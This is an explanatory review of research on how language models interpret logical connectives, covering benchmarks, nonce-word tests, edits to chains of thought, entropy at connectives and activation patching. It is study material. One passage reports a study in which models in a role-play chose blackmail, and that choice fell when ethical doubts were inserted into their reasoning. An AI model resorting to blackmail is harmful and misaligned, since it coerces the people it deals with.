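Models can also give a connective the wrong meaning. *OrLog* (2026), a study of search queries with several conditions, reports that language models tended to treat OR as AND, rejecting items that met only one of two conditions. A model that does this is applying a definite rule, the one for AND, so it treats the connective as more than a gap between two statements.

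### The same logic in different words

The reverse test changes the wording but keeps the logic, so a competent reader's answer should stay the same. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) rewrote reasoning problems in convoluted but supposedly equivalent forms. They report that performance dropped by an average of 28.8%.

That figure is a relative loss, so a fall from 50% to 40% accuracy would count as 20%. Borah and colleagues report it for six models, but it matches the average for only the four in their main table. Including the other two raises it to about 34.5%. More importantly, three of the four tasks don't involve connectives. They involve family relationships, directions and number series, with some of the numbers replaced by planet names.

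The remaining task has 272 logic problems based on FOLIO, which the researchers rewrote with rules such as De Morgan's laws. One of these laws turns "not both A and B" into "not A or not B". Without worked examples, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 56%, o4-mini's from 92% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78% to 68%.

Some of the rewritten problems are not equivalent to the originals, which makes these drops less striking. In one original problem, any game that sells more than a million copies makes a Top 10 list. The rewritten version makes selling a million copies *necessary* for a place on the list, which is the reverse. GPT-5 answered that high sales were not sufficient and rejected the conclusion. Borah and colleagues mark this as an error and say that GPT-5 reversed the implication, although GPT-5 had followed the rewritten premise.

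The other logic problem for which Borah and colleagues print GPT-5's reasoning is also faulty. It replaces the claim that a group is a wrestling stable formed in WWE with a sentence that, in classical logic, denies it. The researchers used a theorem prover and two human annotators to check equivalence, but a prover can only check formulas, and the annotators evidently missed some mistakes in the English. But the researchers report that two students scored up to 99% on average, which would suggest that few problems are faulty. GPT-5's true loss is therefore unknown.

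In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used a tighter procedure, applying 20 equivalence rules to formulas before having a language model translate the results. They compared six models' answers, including those of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and o4-mini, across 3,091 pairs of problems and found inconsistencies that ordinary accuracy scores did not show.

The models were especially sensitive to two kinds of change. One replaced meaningful names with arbitrary symbols, so that "social media application" might become "property P". This change leaves every connective in place, so the models' inconsistent answers suggest that they rely on familiar content. The other altered the conclusion, for instance by adding "or five times five equals one". Anyone who understands OR knows that adding a false alternative doesn't change whether the conclusion is true. But this group of changes also included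 double negations and true statements added with AND, so the overall result can't be attributed to OR alone.

### Reasoning models tell AND from OR in simple inferences

Thatikonda and colleagues did not run their label-changing edits on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their results don't show how a reasoning model performs when the correct answer changes. The closest evidence is in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), which tested four open reasoning models on 20 problems for each of ten inference patterns.

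Two of the patterns add a new statement to a given one. The first uses AND, as in "It is raining. Therefore, it is raining and it is cold." Reasoning models almost always rejected such inferences. The second uses OR, as in the inference from a duty to tell the truth to a duty to either tell the truth or lie. The models usually accepted these inferences.

Standard logic requires this difference, because "A" implies "A or B" but not "A and B". The difference is hard to explain if the models registered only that some word joined two statements. The comparison is imperfect, since the OR problems were about obligations and the AND problems were not. Also, most people would reject the conclusion about lying, so Ozeki and colleagues count the models' acceptance of it as a failure of everyday reasoning.

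## Can a model draw an inference that rests on the connective alone?

Some small open models can draw an inference from causal connectives such as BECAUSE and SO alone, but none of the 17 in the main study could do it reliably with ALTHOUGH. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on sentences about invented things such as wugs and daxes, so they couldn't rely on facts they already knew. Most beat chance when the connective gave a reason, but they were at chance when it marked something as unexpected. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so these results don't show how the best current models would do.

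### How familiar facts hide the connective

BECAUSE fits between "I prefer Dubai to New York" and "I hate snowy winters" much better than ALTHOUGH, but only someone who knows the weather in both cities can tell. A model that picks BECAUSE has shown that it learned about the weather, but it may have learned little about BECAUSE itself beyond the kinds of statements the word usually joins.

Brubaker and colleagues therefore reversed the task. They supplied the connective and asked what it implied about an unknown city, so knowledge of real cities couldn't help. If a speaker prefers X to Y *because* she hates snowy winters, X presumably doesn't have them, but if she prefers X *although* she hates snowy winters, X presumably does.

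In place of X and Y, the researchers used nonce words such as "wug", which comes from a 1958 study of how children learn grammar. Plants and animals became wugs, daxes or feps, towns became Wugsville or Daxburgh, and events became Wugfest or Daxday. The words rotated through the sentences, so a model that simply favoured "wug" would score at chance. The words are not entirely free of associations, because models split them into tokens that also occur in ordinary words.

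The test has 740 sentences with 41 connectives. Each sentence appears with 12 phrasings of the question, which makes 8,880 items.

### How the verb and the connective fix the answer

A typical item looks like this:

```
Lucy said, "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes."
Does this mean that wugs are leafy vegetables?
Answer Yes or No.
```

Lucy loves leafy vegetables, and BECAUSE marks this as her reason for preferring wugs. That reason would be strange if wugs were not leafy vegetables, so the reader can infer that they are.

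Now suppose she says, "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes." ALTHOUGH signals that her hatred should have counted against wugs. It would do so if wugs were leafy vegetables, so the answer is again yes. Changing only the verb or only the connective reverses the answer:

| | "I love leafy vegetables" | "I hate leafy vegetables" |
|---|---|---|
| BECAUSE | yes | no |
| ALTHOUGH | no | yes |

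The inference requires both the connective and the verb, and Brubaker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't remove the need to understand "love", "hate" and "prefer". But changing BECAUSE to ALTHOUGH changes the label, so the items still test the connective.

The questions ask only about wugs, the thing Lucy prefers. The researchers could not agree on whether her sentence implies anything about daxes.

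The balanced design makes it possible to calculate what simple strategies would score, assuming that "love" and "hate" are equally common with each connective.

| Strategy | Score with BECAUSE (%) | Score with ALTHOUGH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Use both the verb and the connective | 100 | 100 |
| Follow the verb and ignore the connective | 100 | 0 |
| Always answer yes | 50 | 50 |
| Understand BECAUSE, guess with ALTHOUGH | 100 | 50 |

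A perfect score with BECAUSE is no evidence that a model read the word, since "I love leafy vegetables. I prefer wugs to daxes" suggests the same answer without a connective.

The two scores are more informative together, because a model that ignores the connective gets averages that add up to 100%, however it treats the verbs. For example, such a model might answer yes to 90% of the "love" sentences and 30% of the "hate" sentences. With BECAUSE it is right 90% and 70% of the time, an average of 80%. With ALTHOUGH it is right 10% and 30% of the time, an average of 20%. A total well above 100% therefore means that the connective made a difference.

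### Causal connectives beat chance and concessive ones did not

Besides preferences, the test covers examples of a category and the order of events. Connectives like ALTHOUGH, BUT and EVEN THOUGH are called concessive because they concede something that seems to count against the main claim. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time for every type.

| Type of connective | Example | Correct conclusion | Result |
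|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Because I love fruits, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Wugs are fruits. | 13 of 17 models at least 5 points above chance |
| Concessive | Although I hate fruits, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Wugs are fruits. | All 17 at about chance |
| Giving an example | I like wugs; for example, daxes are nice. | Daxes are wugs. | Most at chance, best model 82% |
| Order in time | Daxday happened once Wugfest took place. | Wugfest started first. | Varied widely |

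The best model scored above 75% on both groups of causal connectives (those that introduce a reason and those that introduce a result) and about 50% on concessive ones. Its causal and concessive scores add up to at least 125%, which is hard to explain if it ignored the connective, since the sum would then be about 100%. More likely, it registered that ALTHOUGH does not mean BECAUSE but failed to draw the opposite conclusion. For a model that scored only five points above chance on causal connectives, the excess over 100% is too small to mean much, because the causal and concessive sentences also differ in word order.

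Models did especially badly when ALTHOUGH or EVEN THOUGH opened the sentence, often scoring below chance. A model would err in this direction if it followed "love" or "hate" and gave too little weight to the connective. Brubaker and colleagues break the scores down by connective but not by verb, so readers can't check this explanation.

On the items about time, position alone can produce a good score. In sentences such as "Wugfest happened before Daxday", the earlier event usually comes first. A program that always picks the first event named would score 92.5% on the BEFORE group, but only 56.4% on connectives like AFTER and ONCE, which can easily open a sentence and so reverse the order. High scores on the BEFORE group are therefore weak evidence that a model understands the word. To find out whether the models used this shortcut, researchers would have to examine their internal activity,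 as others have done for SO and YET.

The five best models also did much worse with EVEN THOUGH than with the other connectives in the AFTER group. Brubaker and colleagues take this as another sign that models have trouble with concession. But they count "Wugfest happened even though Daxday took place" as showing that Daxday started first. This is questionable, because a village can hold its fair on Friday even though the next town's festival takes place on Sunday.

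### One reasoning model did best

The best-performing model was a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on reasoning generated by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. Brubaker and colleagues estimate that this training raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points over the base model and 8 over the version trained to follow instructions. The training did not help with concessive connectives.

This was the only reasoning model in the study, and it could write out its reasoning before answering. For the other 16 models, the researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The gain may therefore come from the chance to reason first rather than from better knowledge of connectives.

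Model size and instruction training had no clear overall effect. Models also did no better with connectives that are more common in a large collection of training text.

### Real names raised the scores

Brubaker and colleagues then replaced the nonce words with real names, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale." Scores generally rose, and larger models now did better than smaller ones. A model can answer that mangos are fruits without reading the sentence, so the rise shows how much a test with real names can overstate a model's grasp of connectives.

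Concessive sentences remained the hardest, especially for models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. A model that gets "Although I hate fruits, I prefer mangos to kale" wrong has answered that mangos are not fruits. Background knowledge alone would have produced the right answer, so the sentence itself must have caused the error. The word "hate" is the most likely cause.

### Could a careful reader reject the inference?

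Brubaker and colleagues treat the expected answers as entailments, which must be true if the speaker's sentence is true. On that view, every other answer is an error. But if a speaker could cancel the inference without contradicting themselves, a model might have a good reason to answer no.

The claim that Lucy's sentence entails that wugs are leafy vegetables is too strong, because she can cancel the inference without contradicting herself. She could say, "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. Wugs are little pies, but they always come with a big salad." The same second sentence also works after "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes." In both cases, the inference is a reasonable guess about why Lucy chose the connective. Since both inferences can be cancelled, cancellability can't explain why models did better with BECAUSE.

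ALTHOUGH, however, allows more readings than BECAUSE. *Corpus-based Semantics of Concession*, by Robaldo, Miltsakaki and Bianchini, discusses the sentence "Although he does not have a car, he has a bike." Nobody expects people without cars to lack bikes. The contrast depends on a third idea, whether he can get around easily. Having no car suggests that he can't, and having a bike suggests that he can. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer carrots to sweets" works in the same way, with healthy eating as the third idea. If wugs are carrots, the correct answer is no. BECAUSE can't easily replace ALTHOUGH in that sentence, so this reading may account for some of the gap between the two connectives. Brubaker and colleagues accept that such readings exist but think they are unlikely without a context that suggests them.

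Linguists also disagree about how much ALTHOUGH implies. On the usual account, the first statement would normally make the second false, as rain normally keeps people indoors in "Although it was raining, John went out for a walk." Zhu, in *Even though as even if*, objects that someone can say, "Although the underdog contestant made the finals, she didn't win the contest," even though most finalists don't win. Zhu proposes a weaker condition, that "if she made the finals, she didn't win" must be less likely than "if she didn't make the finals, she didn't win". On this account, Lucy's sentence implies only that hating leafy vegetables makes a preference for wugs less likely. The simplest explanation is that wugs are leafy, but other explanations are possible.

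Some properties cause a further problem because they come in degrees. Brubaker and colleagues give the example "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York." This suggests that Austin has no tall buildings, but the speaker can add that it has some, just fewer. The researchers tried to avoid such properties. One property they used, being an island, is fairly safe, but another, having mountains nearby, seems to be a matter of degree.

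Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such links are part of what a speaker says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* illustrates the dispute with the claim that the queen is English and therefore brave. Kent Bach holds that the speaker has said that bravery follows from being English. Wayne Davis replies that the speaker means this without saying it. On both views, THEREFORE conveys the link, so a model that misses the link has missed part of what the word conveys. The wug questions also require the model to guess what fact about wugs would make sense of the link.

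Brubaker and colleagues report no human scores, which would be the best way to decide which answers count as errors. The closest human evidence is in *Isolating the extra-logical features of but and so*, where Larralde, Moyer and colleagues also removed most of the content that could help readers. People judged sentences such as "There is a B but there is no T" against a three-letter word such as BET. They read BUT and SO more slowly than AND, and the connective affected how quickly they read the words that followed. So people respond to these connectives even in sentences with almost no subject matter, though the experiment didn't test what they would conclude about an unknown wug.

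A model that reasons for longer may also apply a stricter standard. Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different lengths and asked whether "some" meant "not all". With a limit of 128 tokens, it accepted this inference 37.2 percentage points more often than with no reasoning, but with 1,024 tokens it did so 21.8 points less often. Full reasoning did, however, raise its accuracy by 17.5 points on indirect answers to questions, which the listener has to interpret from context. The wug inference resembles both tasks because it starts from a particular word but also needs a guess about the situation, so it is hard to predict whether more reasoning would help with ALTHOUGH.

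### An earlier model seemed to reverse BECAUSE

In *It is a Bird Therefore it is a Robin*, Guerin and Chemla (2023) tested whether BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, and similar models track the direction of connectives. Every robin is a bird, so THEREFORE belongs in "It's a robin, ___ it's a bird." They expected BECAUSE to fit better when the statements are swapped, as in "It's a bird, ___ it's a robin."

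Each connective's score compares its probability in the two orders. A positive score means that the connective was more probable in the robin-first order, so THEREFORE should score above zero and BECAUSE below it. The table shows BERT's average scores on word pairs from four collections.

| Collection | THEREFORE | BECAUSE | SINCE | SEEING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
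| T-Rex | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| ConceptNet | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| BLESS | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.23 | −0.57 |

BECAUSE scored even higher than THEREFORE. Guerin and Chemla conclude that the models treated the whole BECAUSE group like THEREFORE. The average scores support this clearly only for BECAUSE. SINCE had mixed scores, and the scores for SEEING went in the expected direction in all four collections.

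BERT reversed the broader and narrower categories in about 45% of the pairs, so the researchers looked separately at the pairs where it distinguished them best. With the BECAUSE words, its preferences on these pairs were still mostly in the wrong direction, so confusion about the categories doesn't explain the result.

The test sentences may be the problem. "It's a bird because it's a robin" makes logical sense, but people rarely have a reason to say it. Guerin and Chemla suggest that "It's a robin because it's a bird" might even be more natural, for instance when telling a robin from an orangutan. They did not compare the models with people, so the reversed preference could reflect how people use BECAUSE rather than a failure to learn it.

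The study suggests that seeing a connective often isn't enough for a model to learn its simple logical meaning. BECAUSE is about a hundred times as common as THEREFORE in ordinary text, yet only THEREFORE had an effect in the expected direction.

### Learning AND and OR from pictures

BERT learned from text alone, which doesn't directly show whether a sentence is true. In *Learning the Meanings of Function Words From Grounded Language*, Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2024) trained a small neural network on questions about pictures of coloured blocks, giving it the correct answers but no definitions or built-in rules of logic. They wanted to know whether it would still learn AND and OR, as children might.

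One test gave the network a new form of question, such as "Are there cubes that are red or metal?" In training, OR had appeared only in counting questions, so the network had to apply its meaning to yes-or-no questions. Across five training runs, it did better than chance with both AND and OR. It had no trouble when nothing in the picture fitted either description. The mixed cases, where AND and OR call for opposite answers, were harder.

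When the only matching objects had both properties, the network at first usually answered yes to OR questions, in line with the inclusive reading used in its training data. Later, three of the five runs came to prefer the exclusive reading. Portelance and colleagues suspected that competition from AND caused the shift, so they retrained the network without any questions containing AND. Four of five runs then favoured the inclusive reading. This would fit Grice's explanation of why "or" suggests "not both", which also depends on AND being available.

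Another experiment by Portelance and colleagues weakens that explanation. They matched the proportions of AND and OR to those in speech addressed to children, where AND makes up about 90% of uses of the two words. If competition from AND causes the exclusive reading, it should have done so here, but all five runs preferred the inclusive reading. They suggest that equal frequencies may have made the network less certain, or that the smaller set of OR questions happened to resemble the test more closely.

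The training questions may also have only partly determined whether "or" should be read as inclusive or exclusive. One example is a question about how many things are blue cubes or small cylinders. No object can be both a cube and a cylinder, so the two readings give the same count.

These results show that a network can learn usable meanings for AND and OR from examples, without built-in logic. They don't show that text alone is enough, because this network was given a picture and a correct answer with each question. Its world was also very simple, with a small vocabulary and fixed types of question. A picture of blocks can show whether a cube is red and metal, but it can't show in the same way that someone chose wugs *although* she hates leafy vegetables.

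## What happens when a connective in the model's own reasoning is replaced?

Small models often reach a different answer. Replacing one connective in the reasoning with a random one made 41.1% of previously correct solutions to a set of logic puzzles wrong. The new word's meaning may not have been responsible, because connectives of the same logical type did almost as much damage as random ones. Models trained to reason at length usually recover from much larger changes, at least on problems they can solve reliably.

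### Changing one word and letting the model continue

For example, a model reasons about whether the lamp with the AND rule is on. A researcher replaces a connective in that reasoning and deletes everything after it. The model then continues from the altered text.

```
The model's own reasoning
Switch A is up, but switch B is down. The lamp is off.

After the edit
Switch A is up, therefore ...
```

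The model could easily finish the edited line with "the lamp is on", which is wrong. It could also write "therefore the first condition holds" and go on to check switch B.

A replaced connective is harder to ignore in the model's own reasoning than in a worked example, because the model has to continue the sentence that contains it.

The result also depends on deleting the rest of the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing one step rarely had a meaningful effect if the later steps were kept. The paper's explanation is that the reasoning is repetitive, so a model can recover the answer from other steps.

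### One random connective on logic puzzles

In *Where Reasoning Breaks*, Seunghyun Park and Yuanyuan Lei replaced one connective in each chain of thought with a random one from their list. They used ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine, for example, which person lives in which house. The table shows how the answers changed.

| Before the replacement | After the replacement | Share of chains (%) |
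|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 23.4 |
| Correct | Wrong | 16.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50.5 |
| Wrong | Correct | 9.8 |

The model originally solved 39.7% of the puzzles (23.4% + 16.3%). Replacing the connective made 41.1% of the correct chains wrong [16.3 / (23.4 + 16.3)] and corrected about 16% of the wrong ones [9.8 / (50.5 + 9.8)]. Overall accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, to 33.2%, even though 26.1% of the answers changed from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct.

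Park and Lei infer from the gap between 41% and 16% that many more connectives derail a chain of reasoning than fix one. But on a hard puzzle, most new lines of reasoning may fail regardless of the connective they start from. The sample prompt for these puzzles lists six possible answers, so a random guess would correct a wrong answer about 17% of the time.

Like the flip rates for edited questions, the 41.1% needs a baseline, because some correct solutions might fail on a second attempt even with nothing changed. Park and Lei avoided random variation by having the model always choose its most probable next token, but a chain produced this way can still be very sensitive to small disturbances. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), differences in numerical rounding alone made over 90% of one reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems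 diverge at some point, compared with only 2.2% when the model used a more precise number format. These figures are not error rates, since texts that diverge can still reach the same answer, but they show that a disturbance unrelated to meaning can redirect a chain.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found such divergence more often in reasoning models than in ordinary models of the same size. The reasoning models' longer chains contain more places where two tokens are almost equally probable.

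Park and Lei's list has 127 connectives, including "because", "although" and "therefore". They left out "and" and "or" because these words usually join words or phrases rather than steps of an argument, so the results don't directly concern the two words that Yan and colleagues swapped. Park and Lei don't say which model produced the ZebraLogic figures, though its original accuracy is close to the 38.8% that both of their smallest models scored, each with about four billion parameters.

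### Why models are uncertain at connectives

Park and Lei focused on connectives because models are unusually uncertain when they write them. They measured this uncertainty with token entropy, which depends on the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token:

```
H = −(p1 log p1 + p2 log p2 + ...)
```

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more options. For example, after "Switch A is up," a model might give "but" a probability of 40%, "and" 30%, "so" 20% and "however" 10%. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.28. If the text continues with "but switch B is", the model might give "down" 99% and "up" 1%, for an entropy of only 0.06.

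*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote for competition mathematics problems. Entropy is higher when the model is less certain which token to write next. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words like "however", "because", "thus" and "wait", while those with the lowest included word endings and parts of formulas. The paper calls the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can branch there. Once a model has begun a step, the problem and the grammar determine much of what follows, but between steps it could draw a conclusion, raise an objection or bring in another fact.

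Park and Lei found the same pattern on the logic puzzles. For Gemma-3-4b, 40.9% of connectives had an entropy above 1.0, compared with 7.1% of other tokens. For Phi-4-mini, the figures were 56.8% and 23.0%. Connectives made up 4% of Gemma's tokens but 23% of the 1% with the highest entropy.

Entropy can be high because the model's probability is split between synonyms rather than between different logical relations. If it gives "therefore", "thus", "hence" and "so" 25% each, the entropy is 1.39, well above Park and Lei's threshold, even though all four words introduce a conclusion. Park and Lei looked at the five most probable tokens at points above the threshold and usually found at least one other connective, but it could have been a synonym.

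*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help plan the solution, and that many only vary the phrasing. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found that a token's probability barely predicted whether the eventual answer would change at that point, and that some of the clearest turning points were tokens the model had been confident about.

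There is better evidence that the choice of connective affects at least the next few words. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) distinguishes between whether a model writes a connective, which connective it writes, and what content it writes. In a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, the choice of connective gave 1.16 bits of information about the first content word after it. This is a substantial effect, since a fair coin toss gives one bit. However, the paper's list of connectives also includes formatting marks, and some of the effect may be grammatical, since "because" and "for example" lead to different kinds of phrase. The result also doesn't show that changing the connective would change the final answer.

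### Did the meaning of the new word matter?

Park and Lei ran a more controlled test on deductive problems from BIG-Bench Hard. They compared random connectives with connectives of the same logical class, such as "however" in place of "but". They also replaced other uncertain tokens with random ones.

| Original token | Replacement | Correct chains derailed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Connective | Random connective | 22.8 |
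| Connective | Connective of the same class | 21.7 |
| Other uncertain token | Random token | 13.0 |

Changing a connective did more harm than making a change elsewhere. But a replacement from the same class did only 1.1 points less harm than one from a different class, which suggests that most of the harm came from the disturbance itself rather than from a new logical relation.

However, the classes are too broad to settle this. The causal class contains both "because" and "therefore", although one introduces a reason and the other a conclusion. Other classes pair "before" with "after", "if" with "unless", and "either" with "neither". A replacement within a class can therefore reverse the meaning. It can also break the grammar, because the causal class includes "due to" and "result in", which can't simply replace "because". The 21.7% figure would be strong evidence against an effect of meaning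 only if most of the replacements were true synonyms, and Park and Lei don't report how many were.

They also give no sample sizes or margins of error. Gemma-3-4b originally solved about 750 of the 1,000 test problems. If each percentage comes from that many chains, the margin of error on the 1.1-point difference is about plus or minus four points. A modest effect of logical class could easily go undetected, but an effect as large as the gap between connectives and other tokens probably could not.

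Park and Lei's main evidence that meaning matters comes from wrong chains that became correct when a connective was replaced. They report that these corrections were concentrated among replacements with a connective from a different class. In Gemma-3-4b, 61% of the cross-class corrections came from replacing a causal connective. Replacing a causal connective with one that introduces an example corrected 38.6% of wrong chains, and replacing it with a contrasting one corrected 26.9%.

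This could well be an effect of meaning. If a model writes "therefore" too early, it has to state a conclusion, while "for example" may lead it to check a case first. But most repairs would involve a change of class even if meaning had no effect, because most random replacements do. Of the 127 connectives on the list, 21 are causal, so about 84% of random replacements for a causal connective come from another class. The number of repairs that start from a causal connective also depends on how often models write those words, which Park and Lei don't report.

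Park and Lei give no repair rate for replacements within a class, which is needed for comparison with the rate across classes. They list only the four most successful of the 90 possible changes from one class to another. Some of the 90 would have high rates by luck, especially if they occurred only a few times.

### A control that could decide it

The best control would use several replacements at the same point in the same chain. The table shows what to expect when the original word is "therefore". The baseline is how often a correct chain fails when the model writes a new continuation after the original word.

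| Word at that point | Failures if only meaning matters | Failures if any disturbance matters |
|---|---|---|
| "therefore" | baseline | baseline |
| "thus" | about the baseline | well above the baseline |
| "but" | well above the baseline | well above the baseline |

Researchers should use this test where the model itself gives both "thus" and "but" a reasonable probability. Otherwise, "but" might do more harm simply because it was unexpected. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that a replacement's effect can depend on where it came from. In a role-play about blackmail, they inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into models' reasoning. Sentences they wrote or took from other reasoning chains had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at that point had much larger effects,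 sometimes eliminating blackmail.

In mathematics, by contrast, the models carried on as before after 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of sentences they had generated themselves. An unnatural edit can therefore understate or overstate the effect of a word, depending on the task. Macar and colleagues also argue for sampling many continuations from each point, since one continuation can succeed or fail by chance.

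Replacing "therefore" with BANANA would help to explain the 13.0% in Park and Lei's comparison. Their random tokens appeared at different positions from their connectives and often fit the sentence poorly. A model might ignore a word that obviously doesn't belong but follow a connective that fits. If BANANA did as much harm as "but", the position would be the likely cause. If it did much less, the model was probably following "but" because it was a plausible word.

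### Reasoning models recover from whole wrong steps

A wrong connective is a small change compared with those in von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They tested nine open reasoning models by altering their chains at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times. There were seven kinds of change:

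- adding a correct step written by another model
- paraphrasing the whole chain up to that point
- inserting random characters into a step
- replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding an invented mathematical fact
- replacing a step with the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The models usually recovered from all of them. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on 326 logic problems after one wrong step and after five, for six of the models. The first wrong step came 30% of the way through a model's reasoning, and the model wrote a paragraph of its own between wrong steps.

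| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 84.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0 | 88.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |

After a change to their reasoning, the models often expressed doubt, with phrases such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Von Recum and colleagues tested whether such doubt helped by adding "Wait" themselves. On the logic problems, this improved recovery by 20.5 points when the unrelated reasoning came early in the chain. It helped by less than one point after a wrong step, perhaps because most models already recovered from those. Adding one word can therefore help a model recover, although the researchers did not compare "Wait" with other words in the same position.

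Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though another model judged that the paraphrases kept the reasoning equivalent in 92% to 98% of sampled cases, depending on the subject. The paraphrases were more assertive, and the models continued in that style. The models expressed doubt in about 8% of the sentences that followed, compared with 15% in unaltered chains, and most of them also wrote much shorter chains. This is evidence that the form of earlier reasoning affects what a model does next, even when the logic stays nearly the same.

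### Why one study found fragility and the other robustness

The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had originally solved, while the model in Park and Lei's puzzle test had solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Both studies drew some problems from BIG-Bench Hard, so subject matter alone can't explain the difference.

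Jia and Mu (2026) provide the best evidence in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, where they applied the same method to tasks of different difficulty. They took correct reasoning chains, altered one step, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school arithmetic and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. It normally solved 86.5% of the arithmetic problems and 57.9% of the BIG-Bench Hard problems.

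The arithmetic edits changed numbers or operators, while the BIG-Bench Hard edits changed the text of an argument, so the two sets of problems differed in more than difficulty. Jia and Mu therefore also changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems, where the error rate was 64.5%. Some of the other BIG-Bench Hard errors were scoring mistakes. In a random sample, human judges put the error rate at 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels, but this was still higher than the 0% they found for grade-school arithmetic.

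Reasoning training also makes a difference. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed the error in only 16.8% of cases, even though it solved 20.2% of the problems before any edit. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such training, followed the error in 65.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because Jia and Mu kept only the reasoning model's longer chains.

Different scoring widens the gap a little further. Von Recum and colleagues count a problem as recovered in their main results if at least five of the eight continuations are correct, so a model that recovered in 80% of attempts at every problem would score about 94%. Park and Lei judged each edit by one continuation. However, the scores in the table of wrong steps count every continuation separately, and most are still above 90%.

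A wrong connective may also be harder to recover from than a wrong step, because a model can check a false statement against the problem, while a misplaced "therefore" may only lead to a bad conclusion in the next few words. When reasoning models were asked to look for edits to their reasoning in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), their accuracy was usually only slightly above chance, and sometimes below it.

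To test this, researchers would have to replace single connectives in reasoning models' chains of thought on problems the models reliably solve. Park and Lei included a reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, when they tried to improve accuracy by steering or training models at connectives, but they report no replacement results for it. In von Recum and colleagues' test, the same model answered 95.9% of the logic problems correctly after one wrong step.

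## What happens to a connective inside the network?

In the small open models that researchers have examined, swapping "so" and "yet" changes internal states that help determine the answer. Copying such a state from one sentence into another can reverse the answer, so these models respond to the word itself, not only its position. It is less clear whether the state represents a relation between two statements or something simpler, such as a prediction that the next word will be "able". There is even less evidence about AND and OR.

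### Why the answers may not be enough

Two models can reach the same answers in different ways. Brubaker and colleagues kept familiar facts out of their sentences about wugs, but we still can't tell from their scores how a model reached its answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that even broad success can't reveal whether a model uses one general mechanism or many shallow shortcuts.

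A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the negation had no effect on the model. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". The models preferred the correct word to a wrong one in only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, which is close to chance. But in 95% to 98% of cases, adding the negation moved their preference towards the correct word, though often not far enough to change the answer.

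The same could happen with OR. A model that keeps its answer after a swap may have encoded the new word but given it too little weight.

### Copying a state from one sentence to another

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a component called the MLP processes each token separately. A token's list after a given layer is called an internal state, or activation. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final state.

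Activation patching tests what a state does by moving it between two runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a source sentence, "John studied hard, so he was ... to pass the exam", and save its internal states.
2. Run it on a base sentence that has "yet" in place of "so", but overwrite one state with the saved one from the same layer and position.
3. Let the model finish and see whether its answer has moved from "unable" towards "able".

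The usual measure starts from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The logit difference (LD) is the logit of "able" minus the logit of "unable". The normalised logit difference (NLD) is the share of the gap between the two sentences that the patch closes:

```
NLD = (LD patched − LD base) / (LD source − LD base)
```

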